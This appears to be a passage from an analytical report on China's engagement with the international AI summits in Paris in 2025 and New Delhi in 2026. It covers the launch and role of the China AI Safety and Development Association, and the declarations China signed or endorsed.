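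Just before the San Francisco meeting, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published a preview of the network by Gao Longxu. *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) predicted that the network would divide countries into blocs. Gao expected common tests to help governments coordinate and to lower international companies' costs of complying with different countries' rules. But he also predicted that a "core circle" of Western countries would share technology and information among themselves, while countries in an outer circle faced stricter checks. Western testing standards would then become a technical barrier, and other countries would have to choose between adopting them and developing AI in their own way.

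Gao also warned of "involution" (*neijuan*), a Chinese term for exhausting competition that produces no progress. He meant that governments might hold more and more overlapping summits and issue symbolic statements that they had no means of carrying out.

He overestimated what the network would do. He expected agreements with some binding force, and perhaps a system for sharing intelligence and responding to emergencies. The network finished its first guidance document only in 2026, and that document is about how to run a good test. His concern about standards was better founded, because ten governments wrote the guidance without China.

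Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several side events at the Paris summit in February 2025, describes a similar belief among the Chinese delegation that the Biden administration had used the network to standardise testing within the West and so create de facto rules that excluded China. Some Chinese experts feared that China would feel compelled to build a rival system.

### The launch of CnAISDA

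On 11 February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event of the Paris summit. The summit's list of side events described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 spoke enthusiastically about having an institute, Singer and colleagues report, and in July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups then seemed to be competing to become China's institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In a speech at the UN in September, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA's Chinese name has the same meaning, but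 its English name puts safety before development and replaces "network" with "association".

CnAISDA has eight members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- three state-backed laboratories, which are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two think tanks under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

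Unlike the other members, CCID had done little international work on AI, and much of its business is supporting industry associations. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may play the same supporting role for CnAISDA, or may be there to advocate AI development among members more concerned with safety.

Tsinghua is at the centre of the association, which uses the university's address and telephone number. Two of the association's best-known figures, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, work there. Yao, who won the Turing Award, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, introduced CnAISDA at its launch. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads CISS, became the association's main public advocate, though its website did not list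 her.

The document CnAISDA presented in Paris gives the UN the central role in discussions of AI governance and calls on safety institutes to share good practice and discuss common risks. It also calls for a global ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. Singer and colleagues reproduce it in English and Chinese, and the versions differ on an important point. The English text proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls only for early warning about such systems and, unlike the Seoul ministers' statement, does not mention thresholds.

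### Fu Ying's reason for a network

The day before the launch, someone at another side event in Paris asked Fu why China had no AI safety institute. She replied that China had set up a network "with government support", equivalent to the institutes of other countries. She said many government departments, institutions and companies in China were already working on AI safety, and a network would "allow everyone to participate". It would let them share knowledge, build their skills and take part in international discussions. Her centre, Tsinghua CISS, published these remarks in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

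Singer and colleagues give a more political version of the same explanation, in which a coalition spared the government from picking a winner among competing organisations, as a single institute would have required. The rush of candidates in 2024 supports this. However, CnAISDA's members do not include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, or a similarly named body in Shanghai, although Zeng appears among the association's experts. Geopolitechs offered a less charitable explanation, that the loose structure might show the government had not yet decided what it wanted.

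In February 2025 outsiders had only CnAISDA's own claim that the government supported it. That July, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI noted that no official had confirmed this before. It is still unclear which part of the government, if any, supervises the association.

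### What CnAISDA has done

CnAISDA can host meetings, speak for Chinese institutions abroad and advise the government. It does not test models, and its members remain independent. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, which suggests that it was not meant to supervise Chinese developers.

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025. The conference had never before given safety a main session, and CAICT released the revised company pledge there. In July 2026 CnAISDA returned with a closed workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people. Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) says the participants included members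 of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Yao described his team's work on automated tests and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards.

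Paul Triolo, who attended the 2026 conference, gives the most favourable account of all this. Writing for the Asia Society, he argues that foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was were probably asking the wrong question, because China has spread the work among specialist organisations, as it does in semiconductors and biotechnology. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing advanced models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for and how to fit them into international rules. CAICT also runs tests, and in 2026 invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

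Most of Triolo's evidence is about work that the members could do without CnAISDA. He acknowledges that Shanghai AI Laboratory also has weaknesses as a national tester. It develops models itself, so it would be judging its competitors, and there is little public sign that it can demand access to an unreleased model from a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. The British and American institutes also depend on companies' cooperation, but they don't sell rival models.

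Alvin Wang Graylin, who went to Shanghai for the same Asia Society report, came back more doubtful. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. The leading Chinese companies mostly treated safety as compliance and largely left loss of control out of their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

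AI Frontiers called CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" in 2025, and that still seems accurate. Its public record under its own name consists mainly of meetings and a company pledge that CAICT had drafted. The name is still useful because foreign officials who want to discuss frontier risks now know whom to contact, and those contacts have access to China's leaders. A foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would have to arrange it with one of CnAISDA's members.

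Washington would find it awkward to deal with a network. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI in 2026, points out that the United States has a government agency for testing models, CAISI, while China has a network. It says the talks might push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few members with more authority.

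### The international network since San Francisco

China remained outside the network after CnAISDA's launch, and the ten founders were still its only members in 2026. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omitted the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had also dropped from their names. The United States remained a member, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

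The members met again in 2026, in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their new guidance for independent testers of AI models. Testers should first decide what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks. They should keep settings and scoring consistent so that others can compare the results, try hard to draw out a model's full abilities, and keep proper logs. The network plans to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

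The network has published this guidance, so Chinese testers can read it, and they already use some of its members' tools. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its 2025 risk tests with Inspect, software from the British institute. But Chinese testers are likely to lack access to some material. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued for being open about methods while withholding sensitive details, such as test data on chemical and biological weapons. China also has no say in what the network studies next.

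Direct technical contact has been rare. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its export blacklist. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage such contact. The Asia Society judged that by mid-2026 American officials, including those at CAISI, had still "not engaged seriously" with Chinese safety researchers.

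Private organisations have gone further. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, which is not a member of CnAISDA, visited OpenAI in San Francisco to brief technical staff on China's approach to safety. According to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

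## Paris, 2025: a vice premier and a signature

China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and one of the 24 members of the Communist Party's Politburo, to the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 as Xi Jinping's special representative. Its delegate at Bletchley Park had been a vice minister. Concordia AI called the change a significant rise in China's diplomatic engagement. The summit's format partly explains Zhang's higher rank, as does a promise Xi had made to the French.

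On 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France, the two countries issued a joint declaration on AI. Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024) summarises it as recognising both the uses and the risks of the technology. China also said in the declaration that it was willing to attend the French summit, the next after Seoul. Two weeks later, it stayed off the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025* (2025), Lin describes Zhang's trip as a step to carry out what the two presidents had agreed.

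Zhang supervises industry, information technology and workplace safety. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* lists his inspection tours of 2023 and 2024, on which he visited companies such as the carmaker Chery and urged manufacturers to adopt AI. This background suited the broad meeting France was planning, though Beijing did not say why it chose him. The five themes in the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) include the future of work, and innovation and culture. Ding Xuexiang might have been a more obvious choice for a meeting about the dangers of AI. He is the executive vice premier, heads the party's commission on science and technology, and is one of China's top seven leaders.

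### DeepSeek and Davos

China had more to show in Paris than at Bletchley Park. In January DeepSeek had made a new reasoning model freely available, and shares in Nvidia, the American chipmaker, fell by 17% (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025), a China Daily article, stressed that DeepSeek had used fewer chips than its rivals and spent a fraction of the money. Chinese models had hardly any users abroad when Wu Zhaohui asked for open-source release in 2023, but by February 2025 foreigners could download China's best-known model.

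On 21 January, three weeks before the summit, Ding took a question about AI after addressing the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025) gives the official account. He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not feel safe accelerating without knowing that the brake worked. If countries descended into "disorderly competition", he said, AI governance would become a "gray rhino", a term for a large and likely danger that people neglect. He wanted the UN to play the central role in making rules, and cited its record on nuclear safety and biosecurity.

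Concordia AI found that these two phrases had never before been applied to international competition in AI. Top officials rarely call anything a grey rhino, and when they have used the term about finance, the government has also tended to take concrete action, so the remark was probably more than a figure of speech. But Ding also said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition" and already had robust regulation. He saw the danger mostly in what other countries might do, and he did not offer to limit Chinese development in return for restraint elsewhere. China's companies cannot buy the best chips, which gives its government an obvious reason to dislike a race, but the warning may still be sincere.

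### Zhang's speech and a quiet delegation

Zhang's speech on Monday 10 February was blander. According to Xinhua's summary on the Chinese government's website, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he said China would work with others to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements". He mentioned Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and asked other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate more on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

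At Bletchley Park, Wu had called for a system of testing and for AI to remain under human control. Neither Xinhua's summary of Zhang's remarks nor the foreign ministry's shorter one mentions these subjects or Ding's warning about competition. The closest phrase is "safeguard security", in which "security" presumably translates *anquan*, a word that can also mean safety. Zhang may have said more than the summaries include, but Chinese officials evidently did not see specific dangers as the part to publicise.

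Zhang spoke that evening at a dinner in the Élysée, the French president's palace. Xinhua does not name the occasion of the speech it summarised, so this may have been the same speech. Worldcrunch reported that JD Vance left the room just before Zhang began. This may have been a snub, but Vance also left the next day's session after his own speech, without staying to hear Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

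Geopolitechs, which attended several side events, found the Chinese government delegation "quite low-key". Chinese companies and scholars were more visible. Baidu and Lenovo joined 35 American and European technology companies as founding members of a French-led alliance for sustainable AI. At the side events, Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, and Fu Ying shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, according to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025).

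### What suited China in the text

The Paris statement included several things that China had wanted at Bletchley Park and not received, the clearest example being support for open models. The English text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada lists "solutions" as one of three main principles, "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". This wording is useful to Beijing because it lets a government support open models and still apply its own rules about what the models may output.

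Development also received more attention. The signatories put access to AI and reducing digital divides first in their list of priorities, and stressed the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build their own capacity. They also wanted to avoid "market concentration," a concern that in early 2025 applied mostly to American companies.

The UN also features more prominently than it did at Bletchley Park. The signatories acknowledged the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent international scientific panel. Both come from the UN's Global Digital Compact, which Lin Jian had said China hoped to advance through the summit. The final paragraph of the statement, whose signatories included Japan, South Korea and the EU, lists China's 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next "milestones"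 in AI.

China did not get everything it wanted. The statement includes neither the equal right to develop AI that Wu had asked for nor any criticism of export controls or "exclusive groups".

### The missing thresholds

The Seoul ministers had planned to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the French summit. The Paris statement neither sets thresholds nor reports progress on them. It also omits loss of human control, biological weapons, the testing of frontier models and the AI safety institutes. The signatories commended the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", mostly from false or manipulated information.

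The statement has a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", and the signatories wanted AI to be safe, but they no longer described what might go wrong with an advanced model or how anyone would know. CSIS slightly overstates the change when it writes that the concept of safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents.

This made the text easier for China to sign, since China had not joined the Seoul plan for thresholds and did not have to decide now whether to accept it. Signing a text that only "notes" others' commitments did not commit China to them. China did join the other signatories in calling the Seoul meetings "essential" to cooperation on AI safety, nine months after staying off the ministers' statement.

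### How many signed

Press counts of the signatories range from 58 to 64. The official French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is dated 11 February and lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The copy on the Canadian website has the same 60 names, so the best figure is 58 countries and two regional bodies.

The higher numbers come partly from the Élysée, which announced 61 nations, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). Someone may have counted the EU and the African Union as countries, although that would make only 60. Climate Action later counted 61 countries plus the two regional bodies, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration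 on 'inclusive' AI* reported that the Élysée had said more governments might sign in the hours after the summit. Late additions could explain some of the difference, but the official list does not include any.

An early version of the list, in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), caused further confusion. It has 73 entries because it mixes governments with UN bodies, campaign groups and the company Hugging Face. It also includes Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. China is on all three lists.

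### China signs, Washington and London refuse

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, but Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. CSIS reported that Washington disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

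The reverse had happened in Seoul, where the United States and Britain joined the ministers' statement and China did not. China had signed at Bletchley Park and the Paris text suited it better, so its signature was less surprising than the American and British refusals, though Hallam wrote that it surprised some observers.

French officials used China's presence to show that the summit had reached beyond the West. The Élysée's announcement named France, India and China among the countries that had agreed. President Emmanuel Macron said on Monday that he wanted to work on AI with everyone, including China. When he met Zhang the same day, he thanked Xi for sending a special representative and said that France upheld "strategic autonomy", its term for not depending on other powers. This account of the meeting comes from Xinhua, which would naturally choose to report such remarks. Stieffatre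 reports in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* that Macron also wanted a "framework of trust" that would prevent the use of AI for "mass control". Many Europeans would associate "mass control" with Chinese surveillance.

In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), Guo said that signing the summit statement showed China's "positive attitude" to the development and governance of AI. He added that China's work on a UN resolution about helping countries build AI capacity had won praise at the summit. Participants may have praised it in person, but the statement acknowledges General Assembly resolutions only in general, without mentioning China's. When a reporter asked about the American refusal to sign, Guo said, without naming the United States, that China opposed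 "drawing lines along ideological difference" and stretching the idea of national security too far.

State media were more direct. CGTN, the state broadcaster, quoted a British fact-checking organisation's warning that Britain risked its "hard-won credibility" on AI by refusing to sign. Cao wrote that, according to analysts, the American absence gave Xi's Initiative "greater relevance". Cao quotes two analysts, who praise DeepSeek and China's help for developing countries, but quotes neither on the American refusal.

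Americans emphasized the contrast less. CSIS said only that China, America's main rival in AI, had "notably" signed. Vance's warning about authoritarian partners focused on the risk of buying Chinese technology.

### What the signature cost

Human rights were the most obvious concession, because the Paris text goes further on them than the Bletchley Declaration did. The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based" and called for reflection on human rights law and gender equality. But China had already initiated three joint statements at the UN Human Rights Council in 2023 and 2024 about protecting disabled people, children and women from harm by AI, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek recount. They attribute this to a fear of isolation, which made Beijing willing to be active even in a forum where it is often criticised. The Chinese statements emphasised respect for each country's "sovereignty,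 laws, national conditions". The Paris passages on human rights have no such qualification, so China accepted somewhat more than its usual formula, although the text is unenforceable.

Two other passages were slightly awkward for China. The signatories acknowledged the work of the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, none of which includes China. They also called for "multistakeholder" dialogue, in which companies and civic groups join governments. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that China prefers bodies such as the ITU, where governments have the central role. A footnote links the dialogues to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process, which probably made the term easier for China to accept.

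China took on no new work. The main project in the statement, a platform for AI in the public interest, had nine founding members, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, but not China. The other projects were about sharing knowledge of how AI affects jobs and energy use. Some European officials were so disappointed with the results that they told CSIS they might ask for the summits to end.

The signature is also poor evidence of how seriously China takes severe risks. The Future of Life Institute had urged governments to reject the statement because it thought the text was vague and unambitious, so a government very worried about advanced AI could reasonably have refused to sign. At Davos, Ding had asked for "strong and effective rules" agreed by all countries. Three weeks later China signed a statement that contained no rules, and Guo presented it as a success.

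## New Delhi, 2026: a small delegation and an endorsement

A year after a vice premier spoke for China in Paris, Beijing sent Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He held the same rank as Wu Zhaohui, China's delegate at Bletchley Park. More than 20 heads of government attended, so the summit's format can't explain why China sent a lower-ranking official than it had to Paris. China still endorsed the declaration, and a Chinese scholar had helped to prepare the summit's documents.

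### The invitation

India and China had been on bad terms since 2020, when soldiers died in a clash on their disputed border and India banned dozens of Chinese apps, including TikTok. Relations improved after Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, met Xi in Tianjin in August 2025, on his first visit to China in seven years. Direct flights and tourist visas then resumed. Observers saw Modi's friendliness as a response to Donald Trump, who had just doubled tariffs on Indian goods to 50%, according to *China-India relations + Exporting Chinese AI + Economic involution* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. MERICS also saw limits to the improvement, since Modi went home while other leaders stayed on with Xi.

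MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* reported that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, confirmed at a press briefing in late December that India had formally invited China. He did not say whether China would come, according to Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025). China had attended all three earlier summits, so excluding it would have been a bigger change than inviting it.

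More than a month passed before anyone said publicly that China would attend. In early February George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, said that the Indian embassy in Beijing had been in touch to arrange visas for the Chinese delegates. IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India's AI Summit amid improving ties* added that neither the embassy nor the Chinese science ministry had confirmed this. Pratik Mathur, India's consul general in Shanghai, then wrote on WeChat that China's participation showed "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, as NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* reported. Indian officials had announced both the invitation and the acceptance, and they had an obvious interest in presenting them as diplomatic successes.

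### Chen's speech and his delegation

Chen addressed the plenary session on 19 February. The fullest Chinese account is a science ministry report reproduced by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG, 2026). Chen presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and described China's achievements in AI. He said that AI brought opportunities for every country and risks that countries had to face together. He promised that China would help carry out its UN resolution on building AI capacity and support AI development in the Global South.

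The ministry's account does not name any of the risks or mention the testing and human control that Wu had called for at Bletchley Park. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, found that Chinese speeches in New Delhi largely repeated past positions. It adds that Chen praised open-source AI and advertised the World AI Conference, due in Shanghai that summer.

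Chen did not mention WAICO, which China had proposed at the previous Shanghai conference. This is odd, because the audience included many of the developing countries that China would want as members. There is no direct evidence of his reasons. Perhaps the founding agreement was not ready to discuss, since governments did not sign it until five months later. He may also have thought it tactless to promote a Chinese organisation at India's summit.

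Officials from the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the Chinese embassy also attended. Chen held talks with other governments and international organisations, which I-AIIG does not name. NDTV had expected a larger delegation of prominent people, including the leaders of Shanghai AI Laboratory and three scholars from CCID, the think tank that belongs to CnAISDA. Its list described plans, so it is poor evidence of who travelled.

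The Chinese account names one expert who made the trip, Wang Jingyu, an assistant researcher at I-AIIG. He attended meetings of the summit's working groups and an official side event, "Frontier AI Safety Science Dialogue", hosted by the Brookings Institution and AI Safety Connect. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the American consultancy DGA Group, reports that people at side events talked a great deal about loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, while political and business leaders hardly mentioned them in the main public sessions.

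### "All but absent"

Most reporters noticed none of this. Perrigo (2026) wrote in TIME that China was "all but absent" (*World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). *Scaling the summit*, in the Indian science magazine Shaastra, wrongly reported that China had not sent a delegation because of the New Year holiday.

People mostly remembered China's presence at the summit for a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. Galgotias University, in India, presented the robot as its own work at the summit's exhibition, and the organisers threw the university out.

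Chinese companies were missing too, although IANS had expected some to come. DGA Group found this incongruous, since delegates from poorer countries wanted cheap models that they could download and adapt, and Chinese laboratories dominate that market. PIB's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), an Indian government article, lists all thirteen national and regional pavilions at the exhibition. None was Chinese, but none was American either, and many American executives attended, so the lack of a pavilion is weak evidence that Chinese companies stayed away.

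The United States also sent a lower-ranking representative than it had to Paris, replacing the vice president with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. It was still far more vocal than China. Kratsios announced a scheme to include partner countries' companies in American AI exports and a "Tech Corps" to help those countries use AI, while Chen offered nothing comparable. Kratsios told delegates that America was the only AI superpower "willing and able to truly empower partner nations".

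### Holiday, rivalry or Shanghai

The Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday, fell on 17 February, the summit's second day. Companies and universities largely shut down for it. IAPS suggests the holiday as one possible reason for China's low profile, and it probably explains much of the small turnout. It explains the delegate's rank less well, since a vice premier could have travelled that week just as a vice minister did, and it doesn't explain why the speech contained so little. Reports before the summit, which IAPS cites, had suggested that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the conversation, so the low profile was apparently partly deliberate.

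DGA Group saw the contrast between the Chinese and American delegations as a sign of growing competition over AI, and Perrigo described China as India's "strategic adversary". The best evidence for this view is that India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and mineral supplies, on the sidelines of the summit. The signing would have embarrassed a senior Chinese leader attending the summit, but it isn't known whether Beijing expected it.

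Later events count against rivalry as the main reason. In September 2026 Xi himself went to New Delhi for a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. According to the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi, it was his first visit to India in seven years. Deng (2026), in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*, reported for Global Times that Xi used the summit to propose an open-source AI community for the group, with Chinese training courses and help in developing language models. The venue, Bharat Mandapam, was the one India had used for the AI summit. Beijing was evidently willing to announce AI plans on Indian soil. The comparison is imperfect, because a BRICS summit is a meeting of presidents and prime ministers, and Xi's absence would have been news. China also belongs to BRICS and will chair it in 2027, as Xie, Zhang and Xian (2026) noted in *Xi concludes India visit with five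 initiatives for greater BRICS co-op*, whereas it is only a guest at an AI summit.

Rivalry better explains the absence of Chinese companies. Hu Zhiyong, a Chinese specialist on India, told Deng that New Delhi often scrutinises Chinese technology and investment on security grounds. Companies with poor sales prospects in India had little reason to give up their holiday for a trade fair there.

The remaining possibility is that China was saving its announcements for Shanghai. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) recounts Xi's speech at the opening of the World AI Conference there five months later. China also launched WAICO at the conference. Chen's thin speech in New Delhi and his decision to advertise the conference there both fit this theory, but the sequence of events doesn't prove a motive. Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA in Paris in 2025, even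 though that year's Shanghai conference was also five months away. WAICO may have had to wait because its launch needed Xi and a room full of founding members, while a side event was enough for CnAISDA.

### Seven themes and no frontier AI

The organisers arranged the summit around seven themes, which they called *chakras*. The declaration has a section on each theme and attaches at least one voluntary initiative to each. The full text is in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

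| Theme | What governments endorsed | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access, so that all countries can develop and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, with open-source applications "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry | Trusted AI Commons, a store of tools and benchmarks |
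| Science | Fewer barriers to AI research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Collaboration that helps more people to use AI | A platform for sharing what works |
| Human capital | Skills, AI literacy and retraining | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on the workforce |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Affordable systems that use less energy | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure |

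None of the seven sections mentions frontier AI. At Bletchley Park, governments had warned of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, and in Seoul, ministers had described two capabilities that might cause it. In New Delhi, governments wrote only that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". Repeating the Bletchley warning would not have required a new concession from China, which had already accepted it. But the omission meant China did not have to say whether it now agreed with the Seoul ministers, whose statement it had not joined.

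The declaration suited China in several ways. Governments would work together "while respecting national sovereignty", a principle that recurs in Xi's Initiative. The aim of enabling "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI" comes close to the equal right that Wu had asked for in 2023, though the declaration treats it as a matter of cost and access, not a right. The declaration also omits the Paris statement's references to human rights.

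The New Delhi declaration also left out points China had gained in Paris. It does not name the United Nations, although Chen made a UN resolution central to his speech and IAPS traced much of the declaration's language to past UN resolutions. It does not mention the Shanghai conference, which the Paris signatories had listed as a milestone. It also does not mention developing countries as a group with their own needs, which is surprising for the first summit in the Global South.

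Negotiators had softened the wording. DGA Group reports that they renamed an "AI Safety Commons" the Trusted AI Commons and dropped the word "inclusivity", although Modi had made it a main theme of his address. It attributes such changes to "external pressure" without saying whose. The United States is the most likely source. It had disliked references to inclusivity in the Paris text, and its officials were impatient with talk of safety. China had no obvious reason to want "inclusivity" removed, since its own officials constantly use the word "inclusive". DGA Group adds that the EU reportedly withheld support from some initiatives because they duplicated UN work, an objection one might have expected from Beijing.

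### Washington and Beijing on one list

On 20 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories. By the time India published the declaration the next day, it had 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives the figure as 86, the number of countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next few days, bringing the total to 91, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Indian embassy's copy has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, and DGA Group also gives 89.

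China and the United States were both among the endorsers, for the first time since Bletchley Park. China had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, and the United States had refused to sign in Paris.

The two governments still disagreed about international AI governance. On 19 February Chen promoted a Chinese plan for it. The next day Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Both could endorse the declaration because it offers voluntary initiatives and creates no institution with authority over anyone. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reads the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. China's endorsement is easier to explain, since it had also signed the Paris text, though it had more reason to like that one.

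### Liang Zheng and the drafts

China was more active before the summit than during it. Liang Zheng, vice dean of I-AIIG, served as the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. According to the institute, he joined several rounds of consultations and gave detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents.

That work took place while it could still affect the wording. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February was all but final, so nothing Chen said nine days later could have changed it. The plenary, the exhibition and the group photographs were therefore poor guides to China's influence.

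The section on Liang's theme has slightly warmer wording than most of the others. Governments only "take note of" the charter on access and the network for science, but they "recognize" that the principles on resilient and efficient AI "would guide us" in developing such systems. The section also says that affordable AI may widen access and speed up local innovation, which is also the main selling point of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen.

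There is too little evidence to credit Liang with either passage. India is short of computing power and has its own reasons to want cheap, efficient AI, so the hosts could well have written both without Chinese help. Liang's institute and government provide the only account of his role, and they do not say what he recommended or whether the group accepted it. Energy efficiency was also among the least contentious of the seven themes, so outsiders would have learned more about how far India was prepared to let China shape the text if Liang had sat in the group on secure and trusted AI.

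Liang's role does show that India let a Chinese expert comment on the documents while they could still be changed, and that Beijing thought this worth several rounds of a senior scholar's time. But the traceable changes, on inclusivity and the name of the safety commons, went in the direction Washington preferred.

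## How Chinese officials, media and scholars read the summits

Chinese officials, journalists and academics have written a good deal about the summits, but the Communist Party limits what they can publish. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, offers a sensible way to read such statements. Experts rarely contradict party guidelines in public, and some repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. But they have considerable freedom where the leadership is undecided, and their choice of topics is some evidence of what they think.

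Some may talk about AI risk because they want to be seen among the world's far-sighted scientists. Logogram suspects this most when a person's interest is recent and shallow. But it doubts that the talk is mainly staged for foreigners, because most of the statements it cites were made in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and were not promoted abroad. By that standard, an interview in a Chinese newspaper is better evidence of what the speaker believes than an English article for foreign readers, though an editor still had to approve the interview.

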